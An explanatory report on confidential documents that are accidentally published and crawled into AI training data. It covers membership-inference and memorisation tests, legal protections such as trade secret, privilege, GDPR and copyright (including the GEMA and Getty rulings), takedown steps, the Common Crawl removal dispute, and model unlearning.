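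Exercises from specially written mathematics datasets raised that average. On pretraining text, where a crawled contract would most likely be, none of the 15 methods that work without labelled examples averaged more than 0.61. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, AUCs rose or fell by as much as 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. Poor controls can therefore make a test miss a document the model was trained on, or flag one it wasn't.

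Having four copies of the contract in the training data doesn't make it much easier to detect. Wei and colleagues ran four membership methods on their largest Hubble model, and the best had an AUC of 0.62 for obscure book passages that appeared four times in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) attributes the weak performance of such methods to the faint trace that a rarely seen text leaves and to the many phrases that texts outside the training data share with texts inside it.

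Even a method that seldom raises false alarms may not settle the question for a single document. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested methods on a model with 70 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned, which usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. With the threshold set so that 1% of other texts caused a false alarm, the best method caught 12.2% of the training texts. Suppose that the company had put the chance of training at 10% before using this method. A positive result would raise it to

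(0.10 × 0.122) ÷ (0.10 × 0.122 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 58%.

A negative result would lower it only to 9%.

Testing is easier for an owner with many exposed documents. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a single document's membership in the training data as close to undetectable, but notes that combining weak signals from a whole collection is much easier. Suppose an owner pairs each of 1,000 exposed files with a similar file that was never online, and uses a method with an AUC of 0.55. If the developer trained on the exposed files, the exposed file should score higher in about 550 pairs. Chance alone would give about 500, and rarely as many as 550. This could work for an exposure like Anthropic's, with close to 3,000 files, provided the files that were never online match the exposed ones.

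### Testing without disclosing the document

Pasting a confidential document into a chatbot discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot, which may store the text, let staff read it or train on it, depending on the terms of service. In June 2026, a user asked Google to delete court files containing personal information, in a post titled *URGENT* on the company's developer forum. The user's script had sent scans of the files to the free version of the Gemini API for text recognition.

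Some tests reveal more of the document to the model's provider than others. Sampling requires the owner to submit only the opening of a passage, while membership inference, the exposure score and the single-query calculation of q require the text whose probability the owner wants to know. If the provider trains on prompts, a later model could learn the document from the test, and the owner might mistake this for evidence of the original leak.

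Starting with downloadable models on the owner's own computer is safest. For a hosted model, the owner should first get terms that forbid training on the prompts and limit how long the provider keeps them, then send the least sensitive openings that are still hard to guess. The controls are passages that have never been online, and they need the same protection because they are often confidential too. A company could instead have its lawyers write new clauses in the same style to use as controls.

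### What each result proves

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The text appears only with search or connected files on | The product retrieved a copy | Whether a developer also trained on it |
| Long, distinctive wording appears with all tools off, and the controls don't | The model memorised the passage | Which copy it learned from, or who exposed that copy |
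| Correct facts appear in different wording | The model may have learned from the document or from a report about it | That it didn't guess or work them out |
| Nothing appears in 1,000 attempts | That prompt rarely produces that passage | That the developer didn't train on the document |
| A membership method gives a high score | Training is somewhat more likely | That the document was in the training data |

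The model would most likely reproduce none of the invented contract's text. With only four copies, that result would be expected even if the model had been trained on them, so it would hardly change the company's estimate of whether training took place. It would still help show how easily a competitor with the first page could get the second.

Each result applies only to the version of the model tested. A newer version may have different training data, and the developer may withdraw the old one before anybody can repeat the test. A document owner who expects a dispute should run the tests while that version is still available and ask an independent person to witness them.

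## What legal protection survives accidental publication

The company in the invented example can ask a website, an archive or a developer to remove its contract, but it can insist only if it still has a legal right against them. Accidental publication can end some of these rights and leave others intact. Nine days online might end the protection for a secret price without affecting the copyright in the surrounding clauses.

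### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information regardless of wording, so it can cover a contract's price even if a chatbot paraphrases the pricing clause. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The measures needn't be perfect. A company that keeps its contracts behind passwords and makes one mistake has a much better case than one that keeps them all in a public folder.

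Information that has been online may still be secret, depending on how widely it spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an industry body tried to stop Andrew Bunner from posting a program that revealed its secret method of encrypting DVDs. A California appeals court ruled for Bunner in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that the method was probably no longer secret. But the court added that posting a secret online doesn't necessarily destroy it if the publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that potential competitors don't learn of it.

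A federal court in Virginia had been stricter in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995). It held that Church of Scientology texts were no longer trade secrets after about ten days in an online discussion group. The invented contract was online for nine days, but an obscure page on a manufacturer's website has fewer interested readers than a discussion group about Scientology. The company's server logs could help its case if they show few downloads and none by competitors. The copies on three other sites hurt its case more than the nine days do, because competitors can still find them.

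The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has similar requirements, but information loses protection if it is "readily accessible" to people who normally deal with that kind of information. A competitor could argue that a linked file was readily accessible even if nobody in the trade opened it.

The owner also needs a claim against the particular person who has the information. The *Lerma* court thought that someone who merely downloads a secret from the internet has done nothing wrong. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), where a rival had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website, a federal appeals court held that copying on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Because that reasoning depends on the scale of the copying, it is of little help to the owner of a single contract.

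A company that accidentally publishes a trade secret may improve its legal position by notifying those who obtained it. The US act also covers people who use or disclose a secret after learning that they got it by accident or mistake, unless they had already materially changed their position. The company is therefore in a stronger position if it warns a developer before training starts, because afterwards the developer can point to the money it has spent. The EU directive has no equivalent rule for accidents. It covers later recipients who knew, or should have known, that somebody had disclosed the secret unlawfully, which fits a leak better than an owner's own mistake.

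### Confidence and embargo agreements

An embargo agreement binds the people who accepted it. A journalist who receives a report early under an embargo may be liable for publishing it before the embargo ends, but a stranger who downloads the same report from an open web address has made no such agreement.

English law can impose a duty of confidence without any agreement. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, about a former intelligence officer's memoirs, Lord Goff imagined an electric fan blowing a confidential document out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picked it up would owe the duty because the document was obviously confidential. He also said that the duty ends once the information is in the public domain. The House of Lords refused to keep restraining the newspapers because the book was already on sale abroad.

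A short exposure doesn't always put information in the public domain. In 2009 the *Guardian* published leaked Barclays documents about tax schemes on its website for a few hours. The High Court upheld an injunction against the paper even though copies remained on other sites, because the documents were not yet generally available.

Unlike Lord Goff's passer-by, a crawler operator usually hasn't seen the document. The UK Supreme Court held in *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013) that a person who neither knew nor should have known that information was confidential isn't liable for misusing it. Crawling a document doesn't give the operator that knowledge, even if every page is marked "confidential". The operator can gain it from a letter sent by the document's owner, provided the contents haven't become public in the meantime.

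### Legal privilege

Privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. It matters to a document's owner who expects a lawsuit, because an opponent who finds the lawyer's advice online may try to use it in court.

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure doesn't waive privilege if

1. it was inadvertent,
2. the holder had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and
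3. the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

The rule covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, such as a privileged email handed over among thousands of others. For a file left open on the web, courts often have to rely on state law or older case law, though they tend to consider much the same factors.

*Harleysville Insurance v. Holding Funeral Home* (2017) shows how hard it can be to predict whether accidental publication waives privilege. An insurer's investigator put a complete claims file in an online folder that anyone with the link could open. The opposing lawyers found the link in another document and read the file. A magistrate judge held that the insurer had waived privilege and compared its conduct to leaving the file on a bench in a public square. The district judge later overturned the finding of waiver.

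Privilege controls what an opponent can use as evidence. It doesn't require an archive to delete a page or a developer to retrain a model, so the document's owner needs another legal basis to demand either.

### Classified documents

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, a leak doesn't automatically declassify a government document. Only an official with the proper authority can do that. This is partly because a leaked document may be fake or incomplete, and if the government treated every accurate leak as declassified, it would confirm which leaks were accurate.

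In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to prevent its former contractors from confirming that the CIA had held a prisoner at a site in Poland, even though journalists and a European court had already concluded that it had.

Classification restricts officials and contractors much more than it restricts the public. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Espionage laws can also apply to people outside government, but classification alone doesn't give the government a general right to have a text removed from every archive and dataset.

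### Personal data that is already public

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including information that anyone can look up. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this principle under an earlier law in the 2008 *Satamedia* case, which involved a Finnish company that republished tax details of about 1.2 million people. The court held that the law covered the company's use of the data, even though the authorities had already made it public.

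Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a lawful basis for training on personal data, usually the claim that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. Health records and other sensitive data need a further justification. One is that the person has "manifestly made public" the information, which patients haven't done when a hospital's misconfigured server exposes their records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to the regulation that AI training can be a legitimate interest and that people have an unconditional right to object.

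Data protection rights belong to the people the data describes. If an accidentally published contract names a delivery manager, she can ask for her details to be erased, but the company can't use her rights to protect the price in the contract.

Many US state privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. In California and Virginia, the exemption covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person it describes or by widely distributed media. The US health privacy rule doesn't protect a medical record from a stranger who copies it, because the rule binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors.

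Hong and colleagues object that such exemptions leave AI developers free to scrape the web indiscriminately. The person described in a document may not have uploaded it or agreed to the upload, and an opt-out is little use to someone who doesn't know a dataset contains their details. Websites may also add restrictions too late. CommonPool's curators used web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many sites began restricting AI crawlers only in 2023.

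The main argument for keeping the exemption is that people need to be able to use public facts. Without it, journalists, search engines and historians might need a justification for every name they copied. The US Constitution also limits how far a state could go in removing it. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department had mistakenly left a report naming a rape victim in its press room, and a newspaper printed her name. The Supreme Court overturned the damages she had won, because the newspaper had lawfully obtained truthful information that the government itself had released.

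The wording of the state laws allows a middle position. A hospital record exposed by mistake was not "lawfully made available" by the patient, so the exemption depends on what the developer could reasonably believe. In documentation quoted by Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's curators wrote that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", so they can't easily claim a reasonable belief that everything in it was meant to be public. A legislature could keep the exemption for court records and news reports and withdraw it for passports, medical files and bank cards, which software can often recognise. That would still miss sensitive details in ordinary prose.

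### Copyright in the document

Copyright is often the easiest right to use against a stranger because it doesn't depend on secrecy. It arises when somebody writes down an original text, and accidental publication doesn't end it. But the claimant must own the copyright, and the copyright in a contract may belong to the law firm that drafted it. Standard clauses may also not be original enough to qualify.

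In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had obtained a leaked copy of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. It quoted about 300 words of them in an article shortly before *Time* was due to publish an authorised extract. The Court held that this was not fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission, and gave weight to Ford's right to decide when his words first appeared. *The Nation* was free to report the facts in the memoirs. Copyright law would likewise not stop a competitor from repeating the price in the invented contract, or a chatbot from stating it in new words.

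US courts have disagreed over whether copying texts to train AI is fair use. In a case brought by Thomson Reuters, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the AI company Ross Intelligence's copying to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Ross had been building a legal research tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' own. In 2025, a judge in California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), he called harm to the market for the original the most important factor and found that the authors hadn't proved any. The owner of a confidential contract would also struggle to prove such harm, since it has no plans to sell the text.

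EU copyright law allows commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the miner has lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved its rights. The law treats material freely available online as lawfully accessible, which favours the miner. The owner can argue that it never chose to make the file available, but it probably won't have attached a machine-readable reservation to a document it didn't know was public.

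### Whether a model contains the text

A developer might delete every copy of a dataset but keep running a model trained on it. The document owner's claim over the model depends partly on whether the law treats the model as containing the text. European regulators, a German court and an English court have reached different conclusions on this, largely because they considered different questions and evidence.

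The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it meets two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use to get the data. If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to it, and in serious cases a regulator can order the developer to erase the model.

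The board did not specify how low a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. A thousand failed attempts to extract a passage might not satisfy a regulator if the passage came from a medical record and the chatbot had millions of users. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that memorising personal data is processing that needs legal justification, whether or not anyone extracts the data, and that the harm grows as the data becomes easier to obtain. They acknowledge that rights to see, correct or erase data are hard to apply when a model has no separate record to open.

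In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. In its judgment, published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court treated memorised lyrics as copies inside the model.

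GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. For some tests, they set up custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off and instructions describing it as an expert on lyrics. The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised them. It ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*.

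The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model that made up each song. German copyright law covers copies in any form, and it was enough that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that people could make them perceptible again by prompting the model. The mining exception covered the preparation of the training data, but not the memorisation (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that putting lyrics online implied consent to training. An owner who published by mistake would have an even stronger case against implied consent.

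TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes fairly short outputs: one of just over 70 words, another with 25 consecutive words, and some with as few as 15. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data, so GEMA didn't have to prove what the invented company would find hardest to prove. If nobody had known what the model was trained on, 15 words would have been weak evidence of memorisation.

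The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Munich Regional Court I (2026) barred Suno from storing the songs at issue as model parameters in Germany, where an outside provider kept copies of the model on its servers. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, but nothing about the melody, and complained about the music Suno generated. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. The court also barred Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can bring claims over foreign acts in this way, so the owner of a contract can't.

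In England, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because Stability trained the model outside the UK, but it still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But the model had to be or contain a copy, and using copies to make it wasn't enough. She found that Stable Diffusion's parameters "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

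The English and German rulings conflict less than they appear to. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the judge didn't have to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's. An English court could still find that a model contains a copy if a claimant proved that the model reproduced a particular text. The Munich court relied on outputs that matched the songs, and did not hold that a model contains everything it was trained on.

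None of this is settled. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI judgment was under appeal. Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions don't bind the court, but the court's judgments on EU copyright law bind German courts.

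The disagreement may never matter for the invented contract. The company would need to find a model that reproduces its clauses, and it probably won't, because the training data contains only four copies. Its claims over the copies on websites and in datasets don't depend on what any model contains.

### The grounds for a demand

| Protection | What the owner must show | What it lets the owner demand |
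|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Reasonable precautions, information that competitors still don't generally know, and wrongful acquisition or use | An end to use and disclosure, destruction of copies, damages |
| Confidence or embargo | Confidential information that is not yet public, and a recipient who agreed to secrecy or had notice of it | An injunction against use or publication, damages |
| Legal privilege | An inadvertent disclosure, reasonable precautions and prompt correction | Return of the document and its exclusion from evidence |
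| Classification | That no authorised official has declassified the document | Continued secrecy from officials and contractors, and no official confirmation |
| Personal data, EU | That the information concerns an identifiable person, who must usually make the demand | Access, erasure or an end to processing, subject to exceptions |
| Personal data, many US states | The same, and that the "publicly available" exemption doesn't apply | Usually access and deletion, from businesses the law covers |
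| Copyright in the document | Ownership of original wording and copying that no exception allows | Removal of copies, an injunction, damages |
| Copyright in a memorised text, under the Munich rulings | Ownership, and matching output from simple prompts | An end to storing the text in models in Germany, information about its use, damages |

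## Getting copies taken down

A legal right helps only against somebody who has a copy and whom the owner can find. The owner can deal with some copies without asking anyone, and those should come first. A sensible order of work is:

1. Close the source.
2. Revoke any passwords or access keys in the document.
3. Clear the copies held by content delivery services and search engines.
4. Ask other websites to delete their copies.
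5. Ask web archives, dataset hosts and AI companies to delete theirs.

This order stops deleted copies from coming back. If a delivery service clears its stored copy while the original is still public, the next visitor's request creates a new one. The early steps are also quick and easy to check, while a request to an AI company can take months and end without a clear answer.

### Closing the source and clearing caches

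After a link is removed, anyone who has the address can still fetch the file. The owner has to delete the file or put it behind a working login, then test the old address from an outside connection. The OBR's staff switched on password protection, but the downloads continued. Before deleting anything, the owner should save the server logs and a private copy of the exact file to help find other copies later.

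Whoever has the contract with the content delivery network then needs to clear the network's cached copies worldwide. The next step is to remove the file from search results. Google lets the verified owner of a site hide an address from its results for about six months, which gives its crawler time to find that the file is gone. Anyone can ask Google to refresh a result from someone else's site, but only after the page has changed or been removed.

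After removing a file, some owners also block its address in robots.txt. This can keep the old listing in search results, because a crawler that obeys the block can't revisit the address and detect that the file is gone.

A search company may still have a copy of a document that no longer appears in its search results, as Lasso found with Copilot, so the owner should also ask a chatbot with web search about the document, without quoting anything confidential.

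### Why revoking a key works better than deleting it

Revoking a key once, at the service that accepts it, makes every copy useless, whereas deletion has to reach every copy, including those the owner doesn't know about.

After finding live secrets from roughly 12,000 websites in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, Truffle Security contacted the services whose customers were most affected. Together those services revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Leon explains that the company didn't write to the website owners because most of them didn't understand how their sites had been set up, and sending that many messages might have got them flagged as spam.

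The Walk Score key that appeared on 1,871 subdomains shows how much easier this is. Suppose each subdomain had a 99.9% chance of successfully deleting the key. The chance that all of them would succeed is

0.999¹⁸⁷¹ = about 15%,

and the key would still be in the archive. Walk Score could disable it with one change, although the sites using it would need a new key to keep the service working.

Revocation doesn't undo earlier misuse, so the owner should check the service's records for strange activity since the exposure began, including any new accounts or keys an intruder created.

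Some other information, such as a door code, a meeting place or a bank account number, can be changed in the same way, but a diagnosis can't. Leon argues that Common Crawl shouldn't have to redact secrets, since website developers exposed them and the archive is meant to be a record of the public web. The argument is fairly persuasive for keys, which their issuers can cancel, but much less so for medical records.

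### Copies on other websites

When another site has a copy of the file, often called a mirror, the owner should ask the site's operator to delete it and to say where it came from and who else has it. If the operator doesn't answer, the owner should contact the company that hosts the site. US hosts usually act on a valid copyright notice, because prompt removal protects them from liability. If the person who posted the file objects, the host can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant has gone to court.

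Removing mirrors is urgent because each new crawl may copy them into an archive. Suppose each monthly crawl has a 20% chance of fetching a particular mirror. Over six crawls, the chance that at least one fetches it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%.

### The Common Crawl dispute

Common Crawl is an obvious place to send a removal request, because many training datasets start from its archive. It doesn't edit the archive's WARC files after publishing them. Skrenta, its executive director, calls the format immutable and says editing the files would break their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools and indexes.

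Some publishers believed that Common Crawl was deleting their articles. The New York Times asked it to remove the newspaper's content in July 2023, and that November a spokesman said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's attorney told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Other publishers were told that 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their content had been removed.

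Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* on 4 November 2025 that large quantities of this material were still in the archives. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he also checked the files' modification dates and found no sign that Common Crawl had changed any content file since 2016. A search for nytimes.com on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Reisner found more than 1,000 other domains with false "no captures" results. At least one publisher had used the search tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

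Skrenta replied the same day, denying that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. He wrote that nobody there had ever claimed the removals were instantaneous or complete. He added that the search tools were not designed to confirm removal, and that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates the index, "not what is stored internally".

His reply explains the search results but not the percentages. If nobody can edit the files, 50% can't have been the share of articles deleted from them. It might have been the share of addresses hidden in the index, but Skrenta didn't answer when Reisner asked where the figures came from. The day the *Atlantic* article was published, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. Unless Common Crawl made an exception for BREIN, it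 was probably only filtering and hiding those articles too.

Common Crawl could delete a document from its archive by replacing the WARC file that contains it with a version that lacks that record. This would shift every later record in the file, so Common Crawl would have to correct its index. Researchers could also no longer reproduce work based on the original file. Going by Leon's figures for December 2024, removing one capture of a contract would mean replacing one file of about 4 gigabytes, out of 90,000 files. The Times counted at least 16 million of its own records in Common Crawl, so removing those would be a far larger job. The owner of a single confidential file is asking for much less, but Reisner's findings suggest that Common Crawl had not granted even a small request in nine years.

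On 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, wrote to Skrenta asking Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI (*Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, 2026). Some of the alliance's members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without success. The alliance pointed out that Common Crawl's terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time.

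The alliance also criticised Common Crawl's opt-out registry, a public list of site owners who have asked to be left out of its crawls. It complained that the registry was hard to notice on the website and came with no instruction to avoid the listed owners' older material. The alliance attached a list of more domains to add to the registry. The group includes 20 publishers, among them CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

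On 7 June, Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl was still refining the registry, but didn't mention deleting archived material. Two days later, Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that another trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent a cease-and-desist letter. The trade body's lawyers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting members' protected content and remove what it already had. They alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that it couldn't because of the cost of overcoming technical problems. The lawyers were examining whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

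The dispute appears unresolved. Between then and the November 2026 crawl, Common Crawl's blog listed no posts with titles about removing archived material.

### Checking whether an archived copy is gone

A "no captures" result doesn't show deletion, because Common Crawl may only have hidden the address.

An owner can check a removal more reliably by saving the record's position in its WARC file before asking for the document to be removed. They can later request the same bytes directly, whatever the search page shows. If the document comes back, it is still in the archive. If the whole file is unavailable, the cause may just be a technical fault. If Common Crawl has replaced the file and a scan of the new version doesn't find the document, that is strong evidence that it was deleted from that file.

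The owner should then check for captures in other crawls and other places. Since its April 2026 crawl, Common Crawl has experimentally put parts of its archive on Hugging Face as well as on Amazon's storage service. Deleting a file from one service wouldn't necessarily delete it from the other.

### Datasets of text and datasets of addresses

A text dataset such as Dolma 3 contains the documents themselves. If the owner of a contract deletes it from the original website, people who download the dataset still get the full text. Only the dataset's distributor can stop this, by replacing the published version. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of the datasets it hosts, so a removal request has to cover those too.

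CommonPool, by contrast, is only a table of image addresses and captions. If a hospital deletes a scanned record from its server, the address stops working for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The caption stays in the table and may itself contain a name or a diagnosis, and anyone who fetched the image earlier still has it. Hong and colleagues report half a million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets in October 2024 alone, though many may have been repeat downloads or small subsets.

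Blocking crawlers in robots.txt is much less effective than deleting the file. A developer of CommonPool's download program told Hong and colleagues that it doesn't check a site's current robots.txt file, although it does obey instructions attached to individual images. Anyone can also enter an old address into the Wayback Machine, which may have an archived copy. CommonPool's table includes a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file. An owner who still has the exact image could calculate its hash and look for identical copies at other addresses.

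A LAION author said that the hosting website was responsible for the medical records in LAION-5B. That was reasonable advice for stopping new downloads, but LAION controlled the published table and could have removed the addresses and captions from it. LAION withdrew the whole dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the links to the detected material in August 2024. This showed that entries could be removed from a dataset of billions, though people who had downloaded the old table still had the old links.

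### Requests to dataset hosts and AI companies

Small distributors sometimes comply quickly with takedown demands. Sterling (2024), in *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*, reported that a person offering a large Dutch text collection removed it from a download site after a demand from the copyright group BREIN. The collection contained material from tens of thousands of books, along with news sites and subtitles. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*, BREIN's director said it was hard to tell whether, and how extensively, AI companies had already used it. In another case, BREIN reports that a man took a whole language model offline after the group contacted him.

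Hugging Face accepts complaints about the datasets it hosts. Its site also works with a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search some datasets and ask for their material to be removed. Hong and colleagues object that such tools leave people to find every entry themselves. LAION's equivalent search site has closed. These search tools can also help strangers find the records that their owners want removed.

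The large AI companies take removal requests through privacy forms, copyright contacts and legal departments. A company might promise to delete a stored copy, leave the text out of future training, or block it from a chatbot's answers. If it says only that it has "processed" a request, it may mean any of these. Changing a model that has already been trained is a separate and harder task. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to a regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information from answers but couldn't correct it.

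Some rules require a company to respond, but they don't guarantee a useful answer. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to naming a contact for complaints. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond when a person asks it to erase their data, and up to three months in complex cases. Neither the code nor the GDPR lets the owner of a confidential contract inspect the company's storage.

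An objection made after a crawl can still keep a document out of a model's training data, if the developer checks for new objections before training. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes how the team behind Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, filtered its older crawl data to remove material whose owners had since opted out.

Other companies may have copies that an owner would never think to ask about. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software of selling scraped articles to leading AI companies for training. If that is right, asking AI companies not to crawl a site would not stop them from buying copies that another company had scraped.

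A request is more useful if the owner asks separately whether the company has the document, which datasets contain it, whether any model has been trained on those datasets, and whether the company has deleted the stored text or only excluded it from future training. The company may refuse to answer, but a written refusal is better than a vague confirmation that the owner later mistakes for proof of deletion.

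### When a request attracts attention

People who see a removal request learn that the document exists and that somebody wants it gone. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house that was part of a public collection of pictures of the California coast. The photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site in the following month.

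Several organisations publish the requests they receive. GitHub posts copyright notices in a public repository, and Google sends many of its notices to Lumen, a public research database. When it launched the opt-out registry, Common Crawl (2025) announced that it would publish the full list from every legal request, so that people using its data would know what owners had asked it to exclude. This suits a newspaper, whose articles are already public and which wants developers to see its objection. But if a company is trying to hide a contract, a published entry with the contract's web address could lead a competitor to it.

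A formal request to Common Crawl may do more harm than good if the confidential file is no longer online. Later crawls can't reach the file, so filtering them achieves little. Hiding the file's address in the index makes the old copy harder to find, but a dataset curator who processes the WARC files in bulk will still collect it. Before making a formal request, the owner should ask what Common Crawl would publish and whether it would actually delete anything. If the answers are unsatisfactory, a robots.txt rule that keeps Common Crawl's crawler off the whole site draws less attention, since it doesn't name the file.

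The case for requesting removal is stronger if the document is already spreading or if people could be hurt. A patient whose records are in a popular dataset has more to gain from removal and risks little by writing privately to the distributor. Requests should go through private channels first and include only as much of the document as the recipient needs to identify it. A complaint on a dataset's public discussion page should be a last resort.

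### The contract and its three mirrors

The company in the invented example has already removed the contract from its own website. It can confirm that the old address no longer works, clear cached copies from any content delivery service it uses, and check that the main search engines no longer show the file. If the contract contains the supplier's bank details or a password for an ordering system, the supplier can change those, but the price will stay the same unless both sides renegotiate it.

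Suppose the first mirror's operator deletes the file within a day, the second mirror's host removes it after a copyright notice, and nobody replies about the third. The company can confirm that the first two sites no longer serve the contract to the public, but not that their operators have deleted every backup. For the third, it can keep asking the host and, in the meantime, ask search engines to hide the page.

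The company then looks up all four addresses in Common Crawl's index and finds one capture, from the second mirror. It downloads the record, which contains the full contract, and saves the record's position so it can check later whether the copy is still there. It can request deletion, but on the evidence so far, Common Crawl will probably only hide the address and avoid it in future. It can also search public datasets for the contract's wording and ask their distributors to remove any copies it finds.

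The company can't find out how many people have downloaded that archive. It can't tell whether a private crawler visited the mirrors unless the mirrors' operators share their logs. If an AI company replies that it has no record of the contract, it may never have had a copy, may have searched for only one of the four addresses, or may have kept the text without the address. The company should therefore send the AI companies all four addresses, including those that no longer work.

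## Removing a document from a trained model

Suppose one of the AI companies replies that it did train a model on the invented contract and has since removed the contract from the model. That could mean any of the following, listed from strongest to weakest:

1. It retrained the model without the contract.
2. It retrained only the part that had learned from the contract.
3. It adjusted the finished model so that it no longer reproduces the text.
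4. It added a filter that blocks the text in the product's answers.
5. It left the contract out of the training data for its next model.

Only the first two remove the contract's influence by design. The third is what researchers usually mean by "unlearning", and it often leaves more of that influence in the model than a simple test detects.

### What counts as success

After unlearning, a model should behave as if it had never been trained on the document, with its other abilities intact. The text to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls unlearning exact if the resulting models have the same distribution as models trained only on the retain set. The definition uses a distribution because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly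 different models.

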